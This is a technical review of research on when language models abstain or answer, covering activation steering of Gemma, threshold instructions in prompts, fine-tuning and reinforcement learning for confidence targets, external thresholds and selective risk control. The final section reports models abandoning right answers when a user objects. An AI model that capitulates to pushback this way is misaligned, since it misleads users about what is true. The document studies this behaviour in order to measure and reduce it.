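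The table shows the results at the two extremes, averaged over layers 30 to 40. The middle row comes from all 1,000 questions in phase 2. On the 500 questions used for steering, Gemma abstained about 28% of the time when it wasn't steered.

| Steering | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest towards low confidence | 66.5% | 19.8% | 13.7% | 59.2% |
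| None | 27.2% | 41.6% | 31.2% | 57.1% |
| Strongest towards high confidence | 7.0% | 49.9% | 43.1% | 53.7% |

Abstention changed steadily with steering strength, and steering in either direction had the expected effect. This is good causal evidence that something in the activations controls whether Gemma answers.

This result is much weaker evidence that steering can make Gemma better at choosing which questions to answer. From the most cautious setting to the least cautious, Gemma gave about 30 more right answers per 100 questions and about 29 more wrong ones. Gemma knew the answers to more than half of the questions, so if its confidence had ranked its answers perfectly, it could have answered a third of all the questions without error. Instead, 41% of the answers it gave at the most cautious setting were wrong.

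This is because Gemma's confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones very well. On the phase 1 questions, its token probability had an AUROC of 0.63 and its stated confidence 0.53. (Kumaran and colleagues report 0.81 for Gemma's token probability where they describe its calibration. For GPT-4o, they report 0.90 there and 0.75 on the phase 1 questions. They don't explain the differences.) As with stated confidence, a uniform push doesn't improve how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, so it mostly moves the point at which Gemma starts to answer.

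Even at the most cautious setting, Gemma gave about 1.4 right answers for every wrong one. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right answer does good, a developer would be better off having it abstain on every question.

### Did steering change confidence or the decision rule?

In the two-stage model, steering could reduce abstention by raising C or by lowering T. Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate these routes with a mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides an effect among the intermediate variables, or mediators, that might carry it. They used two mediators:

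- Shifted confidence: the change in the highest probability among the four real options, minus the change in the probability of abstaining.
- Changed decision rule: the change in the probability of abstaining at a given level of confidence. The researchers fit one curve relating confidence to abstention without steering and another with steering, then measure the gap between them.

Suppose Gemma gives its best option a probability of 0.37 and abstaining 0.25, its averages without steering, and steering changes these to 0.30 and 0.32. The first mediator is −0.07 − 0.07 = −0.14. If the original curve predicts a 35% chance of abstaining at a confidence of 0.30 and the new curve predicts 38%, the second mediator is 0.03.

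For each mediator, the analysis estimates how much steering changes the mediator (a) and how much the mediator changes the log-odds of abstaining (b). The effect of steering through that mediator is a × b.

| Route | Effect on log-odds of abstaining, per unit of steering | Relative to total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted confidence | −0.55 | 67% |
| Changed decision rule | −0.22 | 26% |
| Neither | −0.32 | 39% |
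| Total, estimated separately | −0.82 | |

Steering strength ran from −2 to 2, so its total effect on the log-odds of abstaining is 4 × −0.82 = −3.28. This multiplies the odds of abstaining by about 0.04, which matches the observed drop in abstention from 66.5% to 7.0%.

The three routes sum to 132% of the total because effects in a logistic regression aren't additive, so the percentages give only a rough comparison between routes. Shifted confidence was still the largest route, at about 71%, when the researchers controlled for difficulty.

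Kumaran and colleagues state the assumption that no unmeasured factor influences both steering and abstention, which is reasonable because the researchers set the steering themselves. They also state that steering first changes confidence, which then changes abstention. Mediation analysis normally needs a third assumption, that nothing unmeasured affects both confidence and abstention. Steering might violate it by changing several things in the activations at once.

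A bigger problem is that the first mediator doesn't come before the decision to abstain, because both are calculated from the same probabilities. With greedy decoding, Gemma abstains when abstaining has the highest probability of the five options. In the example above, steering moves the best answer from 0.12 ahead of abstaining to 0.02 behind it, which is enough to make Gemma abstain. A vector that only made the abstention token "5" more likely would also appear to work mainly through shifted confidence. The mediation analysis therefore can't show that steering changed an estimate of correctness rather than just making the abstention option more likely.

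The vector leaves the same doubt because it was built from the abstention task, by contrasting strong and weak preferences for answering over abstaining. Kumaran addressed this in a follow-up on Gemma 4 31B. The model first answered a question and rated its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or replace it with "I don't know".

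Kumaran built a vector from activations in the first part by contrasting answers with high and low stated confidence, then removed the component it shared with a similar vector for token probability. Adding the remaining vector in the low-confidence direction during the second part made the model abstain more. Adding it in the high-confidence direction had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. The vector couldn't have directly captured a preference for the abstention option, because the model didn't have that option when Kumaran recorded the activations. The test used only 200 questions and one model, but it makes the confidence interpretation of the original steering result more plausible.

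### Telling a model where to set its threshold

Phase 4 was an attempt to change the threshold with an instruction. The prompt told the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 without writing the number. The model had to answer if its rating was above the threshold and output "5" to ask an all-knowing model for help if it was below. The threshold ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its remaining answers became somewhat more accurate. Each rise of 10 points in the threshold raised accuracy on answered questions by about 1.1 points. The regression also gives the threshold at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain:

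even-odds threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

| Confidence | Even-odds threshold for GPT-4o | If it followed the instruction exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 60% |
| 80% | 46% | 80% |
| 100% | 82% | 100% |

When GPT-4o is 80% confident, it should answer if the threshold stated in the prompt is below 80%. In the fitted model, however, it abstains half the time at a threshold of 46% and about 68% of the time at 70%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as a strong bias towards caution, partly offset because GPT-4o gives its own confidence more weight than the threshold.

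Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o and the researchers used different measures of confidence. The prompt asked GPT-4o to use its own silent rating, but the researchers compared the threshold with its rescaled token probability, which had a correlation of only 0.32 with its stated confidence. If the silent rating was closer to the stated confidence, GPT-4o may have followed the instruction better or worse than the formula suggests.

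For the other models, Kumaran and colleagues estimate the threshold at which a model that is 80% confident is equally likely to answer or abstain. It is about 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek, which they describe as essentially well calibrated on this measure. But these figures leave out the regression's term for difficulty. With that term set to the average question, the threshold rises to about 62% for Gemma and 97% for DeepSeek, so DeepSeek looks too willing to answer.

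Gemma barely responded to the prompt that worked for GPT-4o. It abstained on less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the overall effect of the threshold was not statistically significant. Kumaran and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question when the threshold was 100%. With 13 of the 20, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at that threshold.

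Choosing the prompt this way guaranteed that Gemma would respond strongly to the threshold, so the main result for Gemma doesn't show how it would respond to an ordinary instruction. The choice didn't depend on Gemma's confidence, which still predicted abstention. But adding confidence to a regression that already included the threshold raised the regression's score only from 0.342 to 0.368, compared with a rise from 0.105 to 0.241 for GPT-4o.

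Kumaran and colleagues also conclude that the stated threshold changes the model's decision rule but leaves its underlying confidence essentially unchanged. Their main evidence is that phase 1 confidence continued to predict abstention at different thresholds. But they measured that confidence in a separate run, where the model had seen no threshold, so this evidence can't show that confidence stayed the same in phase 4.

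### How far the evidence supports metacognitive control

Kumaran and colleagues argue that their results are consistent with metacognitive control, which means using a judgement of one's own knowledge to decide what to do. They present the two stages as a description of what the system does and don't claim that separate parts of the network carry them out.

The steering results support the claim that an internal signal related to confidence influences whether the model answers or abstains. Kumaran and colleagues go further and suggest that models can detect errors using information beyond their token probabilities. Their evidence is that stated confidence helped predict abstention beyond what token probability alone predicted.

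Their own tests on Gemma give little support to that suggestion. A probe on the activations just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. The part of the probe's prediction not explained by token probability and stated confidence predicted abstention at about chance level (AUROC 0.51). Gemma seems to use more than token probability when deciding whether to answer, but there is no sign that the extra information helps it recognise errors.

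In the follow-up, Kumaran examined the same question with four non-reasoning models: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. Stated confidence generally predicted whether a model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. This result, on its own, could occur if stated confidence were a noisy estimate of correctness and the model abstained whenever its confidence fell below a threshold, because a graded score usually predicts a decision based on that score better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

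To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. The remainder predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64, so it was not just noise, but it predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence reflects a model's readiness to commit to an answer more than the probability that the answer is correct. This conclusion assumes that token probability captures most of the available evidence about correctness, which is plausible for these models but hard to verify.

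This fits evidence that Gemma 4's activations predict whether it will answer or abstain better than they predict whether its answer is correct. A probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.94 before the prompt introduced the option to abstain, but a similar probe for correctness reached only 0.66.

Training a model to assess itself may not solve this problem. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions. On questions close to the training data, the models' confidence followed their accuracy. In other domains, it followed how concentrated their answers were on one option, so a model that repeated the same error would still be confident in it.

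The original study used only multiple-choice questions and no written reasoning, so its results might not apply to normal use. The follow-up reduces this concern by testing Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 3 235B in its thinking mode on four datasets, one of which required free-form answers. In all 16 combinations of model and dataset, models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by between 5 and 26 percentage points. Stated confidence again predicted abstention better than correctness did in 15 of the 16. But the follow-up steered only Gemma 4, so the causal evidence still comes from two models in one family, neither of which reasoned before answering.

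A model can also use confidence to choose which questions to skip without skipping more of them when the penalty for a wrong answer rises. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 10 points, answering scores better on average than abstaining only if the model is at least 91% confident, since 10 / (1 + 10) = 0.91. Models including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 barely changed how often they abstained as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100.

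On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more for wrong answers, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67%, so it should usually have abstained. Its decisions matched the best choice implied by its stated confidence only 26% of the time. When Wang and colleagues applied the cut-off to the model's stated confidence themselves, rather than letting the model decide whether to answer, its average penalty-scaled score improved from −0.54 to −0.09.

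## Abstention thresholds, stated in the prompt or applied outside the model

The 91% cut-off for a penalty of 10 points is one case of a general rule. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If an answer has a probability q of being right, giving it earns on average

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

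Since 1 − t is positive, answering beats abstaining exactly when q is greater than t.

At t = 0.75, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains an average of 0.2 points by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2). With a 70% chance, it loses an average of 0.2 points (0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2), so it should abstain. Chow established this kind of rule for pattern recognition in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970).

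The rule only helps a model that can estimate q accurately. If a model estimates its chance of being right at 80% but is right 65% of the time, it will answer and lose an average of 0.4 points per answer.

### Putting the threshold in the prompt

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this rewards models for guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know".

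They propose putting the threshold and the penalty in the instructions for each question. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model will do best at some thresholds and a bold one at others. If the prompt states it, a single model could do best at all of them. (They give a penalty of 2 points for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, uses a different scale with the same threshold. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. Answering then scores q on average, so it is still better than abstaining only when q is greater than t.

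That paper includes a case study of four frontier models on SimpleQA, and Moon reproduces its results. The scores below use the scale with penalties, on which a model that always abstains gets 0. The last column is calculated from the scores. At t = 0.9, the score is the share of right answers minus nine times the share of wrong ones, so a model that scores −1.50 must have answered at least 17% of the questions wrong.

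| Model | Score at t = 0.75 | Score at t = 0.9 | Smallest possible share of wrong answers at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 | 17% |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 | 15% |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 | 11% |

All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. Each would have scored better by never answering. The scores alone don't show whether the models overestimated their chances of being right or estimated them well but ignored the threshold.

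### What changes abstention in small open models

Moon designed an experiment to separate these possibilities. It covered 12 checkpoints: three training stages each of OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. Eight other open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters served as a comparison. The short-answer questions came from TriviaQA and PopQA.

The prompt instructed each model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below t, and gave the reward for abstaining. In a second version, Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained on the same 500 questions.

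| Model | Rule only, t = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | Rule and added line, t = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 checkpoints | 24% | 20% | 19% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, released version | 80% | 70% | 68% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 54% | 59% | 88% | 89% | 92% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 16% | 14% | 38% | 40% | 41% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 17% | 19% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
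| OLMo 2 32B | 40% | 36% | 37% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66% | 67% | 66% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

At t = 0.75, the added line raised average abstention in the 12 checkpoints from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should raise abstention.

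A ceiling effect could explain the flat result only with the added line, where the model already abstained on 93% of questions. Abstention also didn't rise under the rule alone, where the model had plenty of room to abstain more. Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B had room under both prompts, and their abstention rose by about 3 points at most.

The line also raised average abstention, from 4% to 54%, when the prompt had no threshold or scoring rule. Other wording changes had large effects too, as these averages for the 12 checkpoints show.

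| Prompt | Abstained |
|---|---|
| The rule at t = 0.75 | 20% |
| The same rule, stated as points won and lost | 24% |
| A paraphrase that says "I don't know" earns 0.75 points | 35% |
| A paraphrase that says to answer only if more than 75% sure | 10% |
| The rule, with a request for a short reply | 9% |
| No threshold, only permission to say "I don't know" | 55% |

The model should make the same decisions under both paraphrases, but one produced more than three times as many abstentions. A developer who tried only one wording and saw abstention rise could easily believe the model was following the threshold.

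Decisions on individual questions are stronger evidence against that belief. If a model's estimate of its chances stays the same, it must decline at t = 0.75 any question it declines at t = 0.5. Moon checked five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99 and found violations of this rule on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for the released OLMo 3 7B. No fixed set of estimates could produce those decisions. The threshold itself might change the model's estimate, since a demand for 99% certainty could make any answer look doubtful, or the new wording might change close decisions.

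With the added line, violations fell to 2% of questions on average. The models' behaviour was then mostly consistent with assigning nearly every answer less than a 50% chance of being correct. For the released OLMo 3 7B, this would apply to 483 of the 500 questions, and it got 32% of those right when it had to answer. Such low confidence would be justified on average, but it wouldn't distinguish the questions the model could answer from those it couldn't.

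The results under the rule alone depend on how the researcher counts abstentions. Moon's grader, a language model, counted a reply as an abstention if it never committed to an answer. For OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, a stricter count that required a phrase such as "I don't know" in the first sentence found almost none of these abstentions. The results with the added line depend less on the counting method because the models had an explicit phrase to use.

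### Giving the model the probability

A model might ignore a threshold because it has no usable estimate of its answer's probability of being correct to compare with the threshold. Moon tested this by supplying the estimate. The prompt showed the model a question and its own earlier answer, and stated a probability, from 20% to 95%, that the answer was correct. It then gave the scoring rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain.

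Suppose the stated probability is 70%. A model that applies the rule gives the answer at t = 0.5 and withholds it at t = 0.9, so its probability of answering drops from 1 to 0. If the stated probability is 40%, it withholds the answer at both thresholds and the drop is 0. Moon's measure of responsiveness is the average drop in cases where the decision should change, minus the average drop in cases where it shouldn't. It equals 1 for a model that follows the rule exactly and 0 for one that ignores the threshold.

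The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. A model that responds sensibly can still score well below 1 if its decisions change gradually around the threshold. A model with its thresholds in the right places and a moderately gradual response would score about 0.22, so the checkpoints did poorly even by that standard.

The released OLMo 3 7B did somewhat better, at 0.093. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at a stated probability of 55% when t = 0.5, 64% when t = 0.75 and 68% when t = 0.9. This point of indifference rose with the threshold, but only about a third as much. The OLMo 3 checkpoints based their decisions almost entirely on the probability stated in the prompt, so poor estimates of their own can't explain the shortfall. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own P(True) about as much weight as the stated probability, which makes their results harder to interpret.

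The models followed the rule better when the prompt replaced the question and answer with a statement that they had a candidate answer with a given probability. Average responsiveness rose to 0.182, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints reached 0.30 to 0.51. The models could partly apply the rule in the abstract but mostly failed to apply it to real answers.

Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 responded more to supplied probabilities, scoring 0.46 and 0.31 on a set of 20 questions. But the threshold barely affected their abstention on ordinary questions, so a model that can compare two numbers in a prompt won't necessarily compare its own confidence with a threshold.

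### Why larger models respond more

Frontier models respond to stated thresholds to some extent. All four models in the SimpleQA case study abstained more as the threshold rose, and instructed thresholds also affected how often GPT-4o abstained in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments. Scale, question format and wording could each help explain why Moon's results differ.

Moon gave the four released small models 200 questions from a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, with the same prompt wording as the case study. None of them abstained detectably more at t = 0.9 than at t = 0.75. Since the questions were also similar, the difference from the case study probably comes from the models. Frontier models are both larger and trained differently, and this comparison can't separate the effects of size and training.

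In three model families, the larger model responded more to a supplied probability, but neither 32-billion-parameter model abstained noticeably more on ordinary questions when the threshold rose. OLMo 2 32B still scored 0.33 at t = 0.75, well above the score for always abstaining, because it declined a suitable set of questions for that threshold. It declined about as many at the other thresholds, so a good score at one threshold can come from a fixed level of caution that happens to suit it.

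The question format may also matter. GPT-4o had numbered options and a prompt that spelled out the procedure, while Moon's models had to work out the procedure themselves. Moon also cites experiments by Wu and colleagues (2025) in which frontier models made better decisions when the prompt separated answering, estimating confidence and weighing the payoffs. Separate steps could help because each later step can use a number already in the text.

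Wording still matters in larger models, as Gemma 3 27B's weak response to GPT-4o's prompt showed. Wording may also help explain why stated penalties hardly affected GPT-5-mini, because a model has to convert a penalty into a threshold before applying it. No experiment has varied size, format and wording independently within one model family, so their separate effects remain uncertain.

The newest models do much better than always abstaining when a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions launched in October 2026, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which is the payoff rule with a penalty of 1, or t = 0.5. A model that always abstained would score 0. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

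The models differ greatly in caution, which these scores don't show. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, so its score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrong. Artificial Analysis reports that Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer, rather than a refusal or a partial answer, to 11% of the questions it didn't get right. Together with its score, this implies that it was right on about 59% of all questions and wrong on about 5%. The last two columns show what the same replies would earn with larger penalties, if partial answers earn nothing.

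| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 | Score at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 0.46 | 0.02 | −1.30 |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but if it stayed as cautious as it is now, it would score about the same as always abstaining at t = 0.75 and much worse at t = 0.9. It might become more cautious if the prompt stated a higher threshold. The benchmark's published figures don't vary the threshold, so they show how cautious each model is by default but not whether it can adjust.

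### Training a model to follow the threshold

Training might make a model follow a threshold when a prompt alone doesn't. Moon fine-tuned the released OLMo 3 7B on 2,276 trivia questions, with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 in the prompts. In the training examples, the model answered when its recalibrated P(True) was above the threshold and said "I don't know" otherwise.

| Threshold in the prompt | In the training data? | Questions answered |
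|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No | 17% |
| 0.5 | Yes | 31% |
| 0.6 | No | 4% |
| 0.75 | No | 1% |
| 0.9 | Yes | 0% |

The model answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, although 0.3 is the more permissive threshold. Its trained abstention also depended on the exact prompt. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question, the share it answered at t = 0.75 rose from 1% to about 94%.

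Moon then trained another version on four thresholds instead of two. It answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and it almost never answered a question at a higher threshold after declining it at a lower one. This version responded to thresholds much more sensibly, but the request for a short reply still brought the share answered at 0.75 back up to 93%.

Reinforcement learning has produced a more gradual response to the threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the payoff rule as the reward and a different threshold in each prompt. An earlier attempt with the same reward had left abstention flat across thresholds, and they traced much of the problem to a step that rescales the rewards.

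The standard method, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose three of four responses abstain and one is wrong. At t = 0.5 the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −1, and at t = 0.9 they are 0, 0, 0 and −9. After the division, the wrong response gets −1.73 in both cases, so the model receives the same correction even though the penalty is nine times as large at t = 0.9.

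This happens whenever a group contains only two kinds of outcome, and most groups contained one or two. He and colleagues therefore stopped dividing by the standard deviation. Without that division, prompts with high thresholds could dominate training, because the penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1. To prevent this, they multiplied all the rewards for a prompt by (1 − t)^b, where b rises from 0 to 1 during training. At b = 1, the reward is 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. The scaling doesn't change the best decision, because it multiplies every reward for a prompt by the same positive number.

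After this training, average abstention over eight benchmarks rose from about 19% at a threshold of 0.1 to about 49% at 0.9. Accuracy on answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. With the earlier method, the same model's results barely changed with the threshold.

A 4-billion-parameter model can therefore learn to adjust its caution to a number in the prompt, which suggests that scale doesn't fully explain Moon's results. The control is still rough, since accuracy at the highest setting was 81%, short of the 90% target. Moon's experience with the request for short replies also suggests testing such models with prompts that differ from their training data, because good results may not carry over to new wording.

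### Comparing confidence with a threshold outside the model

A developer can apply the threshold in ordinary code instead of relying on the model to do it. In the version Moon tested, the model first answers under an instruction never to abstain. The software then measures P(True) for that answer in a fresh chat, converts it into an estimated probability that the answer is correct, and shows the answer only if the estimate is above t.

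The conversion uses isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve to results on questions with known answers. If answers with a P(True) near 0.95 are right only 60% of the time, the curve maps 0.95 to about 0.6. Raising the threshold can't increase coverage, because any estimate above 0.9, for example, is also above 0.5.

The table compares this method with the prompt that contained the rule and the "I abstain" line. The figures are averages over the 12 checkpoints. A right answer scores 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0. The gain is the average score minus t, the score for always abstaining, and equals coverage × (accuracy − t).

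| t | Coverage, prompt | Coverage, outside | Accuracy, prompt | Accuracy, outside | Gain, prompt | Gain, outside | Gain with perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.005 | 0.001 | 0.047 |

The threshold applied outside the model controlled coverage as intended, but it clearly improved the score only at t = 0.5, where the score was higher for all 12 checkpoints. At 0.75, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. At 0.9, the difference was slightly positive, but changing the grades of about three replies per checkpoint would erase it.

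The outside threshold's advantage at 0.5 seems to come from answering more questions rather than choosing them better. When Moon used P(True) to pick as many questions as the prompted model had answered, the two sets didn't differ clearly in accuracy. The outside threshold captured about two-fifths of the possible gain at 0.5 but only a tenth at 0.75. At high thresholds the software has to find the few answers that are almost certainly right, and P(True) didn't rank answers well enough for that.

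These results also overstate how well the method works, because the curve was fitted on questions from the same datasets as the test. Moon next fitted it on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, which has many more questions about obscure subjects. At t = 0.75, the system answered 29% of the questions and scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. The same P(True) evidently corresponded to fewer right answers on PopQA than on TriviaQA, so the curve overestimated the models' accuracy. When fitted on PopQA and used on TriviaQA, the curve underestimated their accuracy. The method still clearly beat the prompt at t = 0.5, but not at t = 0.75.

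Skipping the conversion is worse. With the raw P(True) and a threshold of 0.75, the average score was 0.65, compared with 0.75 for always abstaining. The conversion needs a moderate number of labelled questions. In a separate test on OLMo 3 7B at t = 0.75, a curve built from 100 questions did worse on average than always abstaining, while one built from 200 did better. Using all 2,540 questions helped only slightly more.

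Stated confidence is simpler to compare with a threshold because it doesn't require token probabilities, but thresholds on the raw figures give poor control over abstention. The released Tulu 3 8B stated at least 90% confidence for 99% of its answers, and OLMo 3 7B did so for 93%, so thresholds of 50% and 75% would let through almost the same answers.

Training a model to state calibrated confidence doesn't necessarily fix this. In a study of stated confidence in reasoning models, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward based on the Brier score, which improved ECE but not AUROC. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, while average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower. A cut-off that worked on the easier problems would let through far too many errors on the hard ones.

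Applying a threshold to stated confidence outside the model can still be worthwhile, as it was for GPT-5-mini. But a rule stated in the prompt can occasionally do as well as an outside threshold. At t = 0.75, OLMo 2 32B scored 0.833 when it decided for itself whether to abstain and 0.826 with an outside threshold on P(True).

### Selective risk control

Recalibrating a score doesn't guarantee any particular error rate on new questions, but selective risk control adds a guarantee under certain conditions. The selective risk is the share of answered questions that the system gets wrong. A developer chooses a maximum risk, such as 10%, and an acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, such as 5%. The method then looks for the lowest cut-off at which labelled questions give strong enough evidence that the risk is below the maximum. Geifman and El-Yaniv gave an algorithm for this in *Selective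 Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017).

Suppose a cut-off lets through n labelled questions and the model gets k of them wrong. If the true risk were 10%, the probability of seeing k errors or fewer would be

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(n − i)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. A higher true risk would make so few errors even less likely. The developer accepts the cut-off if this probability is at most 5%.

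If the true error rate is 10%, the probability of four or fewer errors in 100 answered questions is 2.4%, and the probability of five or fewer is 5.8%. The cut-off therefore passes only with four errors or fewer, an observed error rate well below the 10% limit. Even with no errors, it needs at least 29 answered questions to pass.

Trying several cut-offs gives more chances for a lucky result, so the developer has to divide the 5% among them. A search that repeatedly halves a list of 1,000 labelled questions tests about ten cut-offs, which leaves 0.5% for each and allows at most two errors in 100.

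High accuracy would be hard to guarantee with Moon's small models. At t = 0.9, the threshold applied outside the model let through about 20 of the 500 questions, too few to guarantee a risk of at most 10% even if every answer had been right.

Limiting the risk also differs from following the payoff rule. Suppose half of a system's answers have a 95% chance of being right and the other half a 65% chance. Average accuracy is 80%, so the system can give every answer and still meet a 25% limit on errors. But with a penalty of 3 points per error, each answer in the weaker half loses 0.4 points on average, so a system following the payoff rule would withhold those answers. A developer who knows the penalty for an error should use the payoff rule, while one who must meet a fixed error rate needs risk control.

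The guarantee assumes that the labelled questions and the future ones are independent draws from the same population. Moving from TriviaQA to PopQA breaks this assumption, and so can real users who ask about new subjects. The model, its prompt and the way the software computes confidence also have to stay the same. A vendor's update to the model can invalidate a cut-off even if the developer's code doesn't change.

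The method also needs correct labels. Moon's main grader disagreed with carefully checked labels on 3% of a random sample of replies, which is a serious problem when the method allows only four errors in 100.

Even when all these conditions hold, the guarantee is for the average error rate over all answered questions, not for each kind of question. If 80 of 100 answers are about famous people and 4 of those are wrong, the system can get 6 of the 20 answers about obscure people wrong and still have a 10% error rate. Someone who asks only about obscure people would get a wrong answer 30% of the time.

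## When models revise an answer: doubt, argument and evidence

A threshold determines whether a model gives an answer. If the user then objects, the model must keep or change its answer. Models differ greatly in how they respond to objections at their default settings, and the same model can respond very differently to two kinds of objection.

### Answer, challenge, second answer

In most experiments on revision, such as the two-turn test of Ma and colleagues, a model answers a question, receives a scripted challenge and answers again. The challenge may be a simple "Are you sure?", an opposing claim, an argument or a document. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which ten models changed 46% of their answers on average when asked only "Are you sure?"

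Researchers often report a single flip rate, the share of answers that change. This rate counts corrections and capitulations alike. *PARROT* (2025) reports that an earlier benchmark, SycEval, found flips in about 58% of cases, most of them from wrong to right.

*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) reports changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right separately for small open models. The models answered multiple-choice questions, then read "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and could write up to 1,024 tokens before answering again. The fifth column shows the share of all answers that changed in either direction, calculated from Lee's figures.

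| Model and questions | Right at first | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | All such changes | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general exams | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | 24% | +5.7 points |
| OLMo 2 7B, general exams | 59.0% | 19.7% | 33.7% | 25% | +2.2 points |
| OLMo 2 7B, school science | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | 18% | −1.2 points |

On the exam questions, the two models changed their answers about equally often, but Qwen's accuracy rose more than twice as much as OLMo's. If k is the share of right answers abandoned and c is the share of wrong answers corrected, the challenge raises accuracy only when the first answers are right less than c / (c + k) of the time. For OLMo on school science, that break-even point is 74.2%, just below its initial accuracy, so the challenge lowered its accuracy slightly. Neither of OLMo's changes in accuracy is statistically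 significant.

The objection may have contributed little to the corrections Lee observed. The models had to give their first answer as a single letter with no reasoning, so the second turn was their first chance to work through the question. When Lee limited the reply to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers. A neutral request to answer again might have produced as many corrections as the objection, but Lee didn't include one.

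Grading errors can also hide capitulation. Software that searches a reply for the right answer will find "Mars" in "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" and mark the reply correct. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that replacing this kind of search with a language-model judge raised the measured rate of capitulation by about 18 percentage points for a Qwen model and 24 for a Llama model. A right-or-wrong score also has no category for dropping the right answer without committing to another, which the Llama model did in 8.2% of cases and the Qwen model in 1.4%.

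### Attached to its own answer, swayed by disagreement

Users describe chatbots as both stubborn and quick to cave in. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) attributes each tendency to a separate bias.

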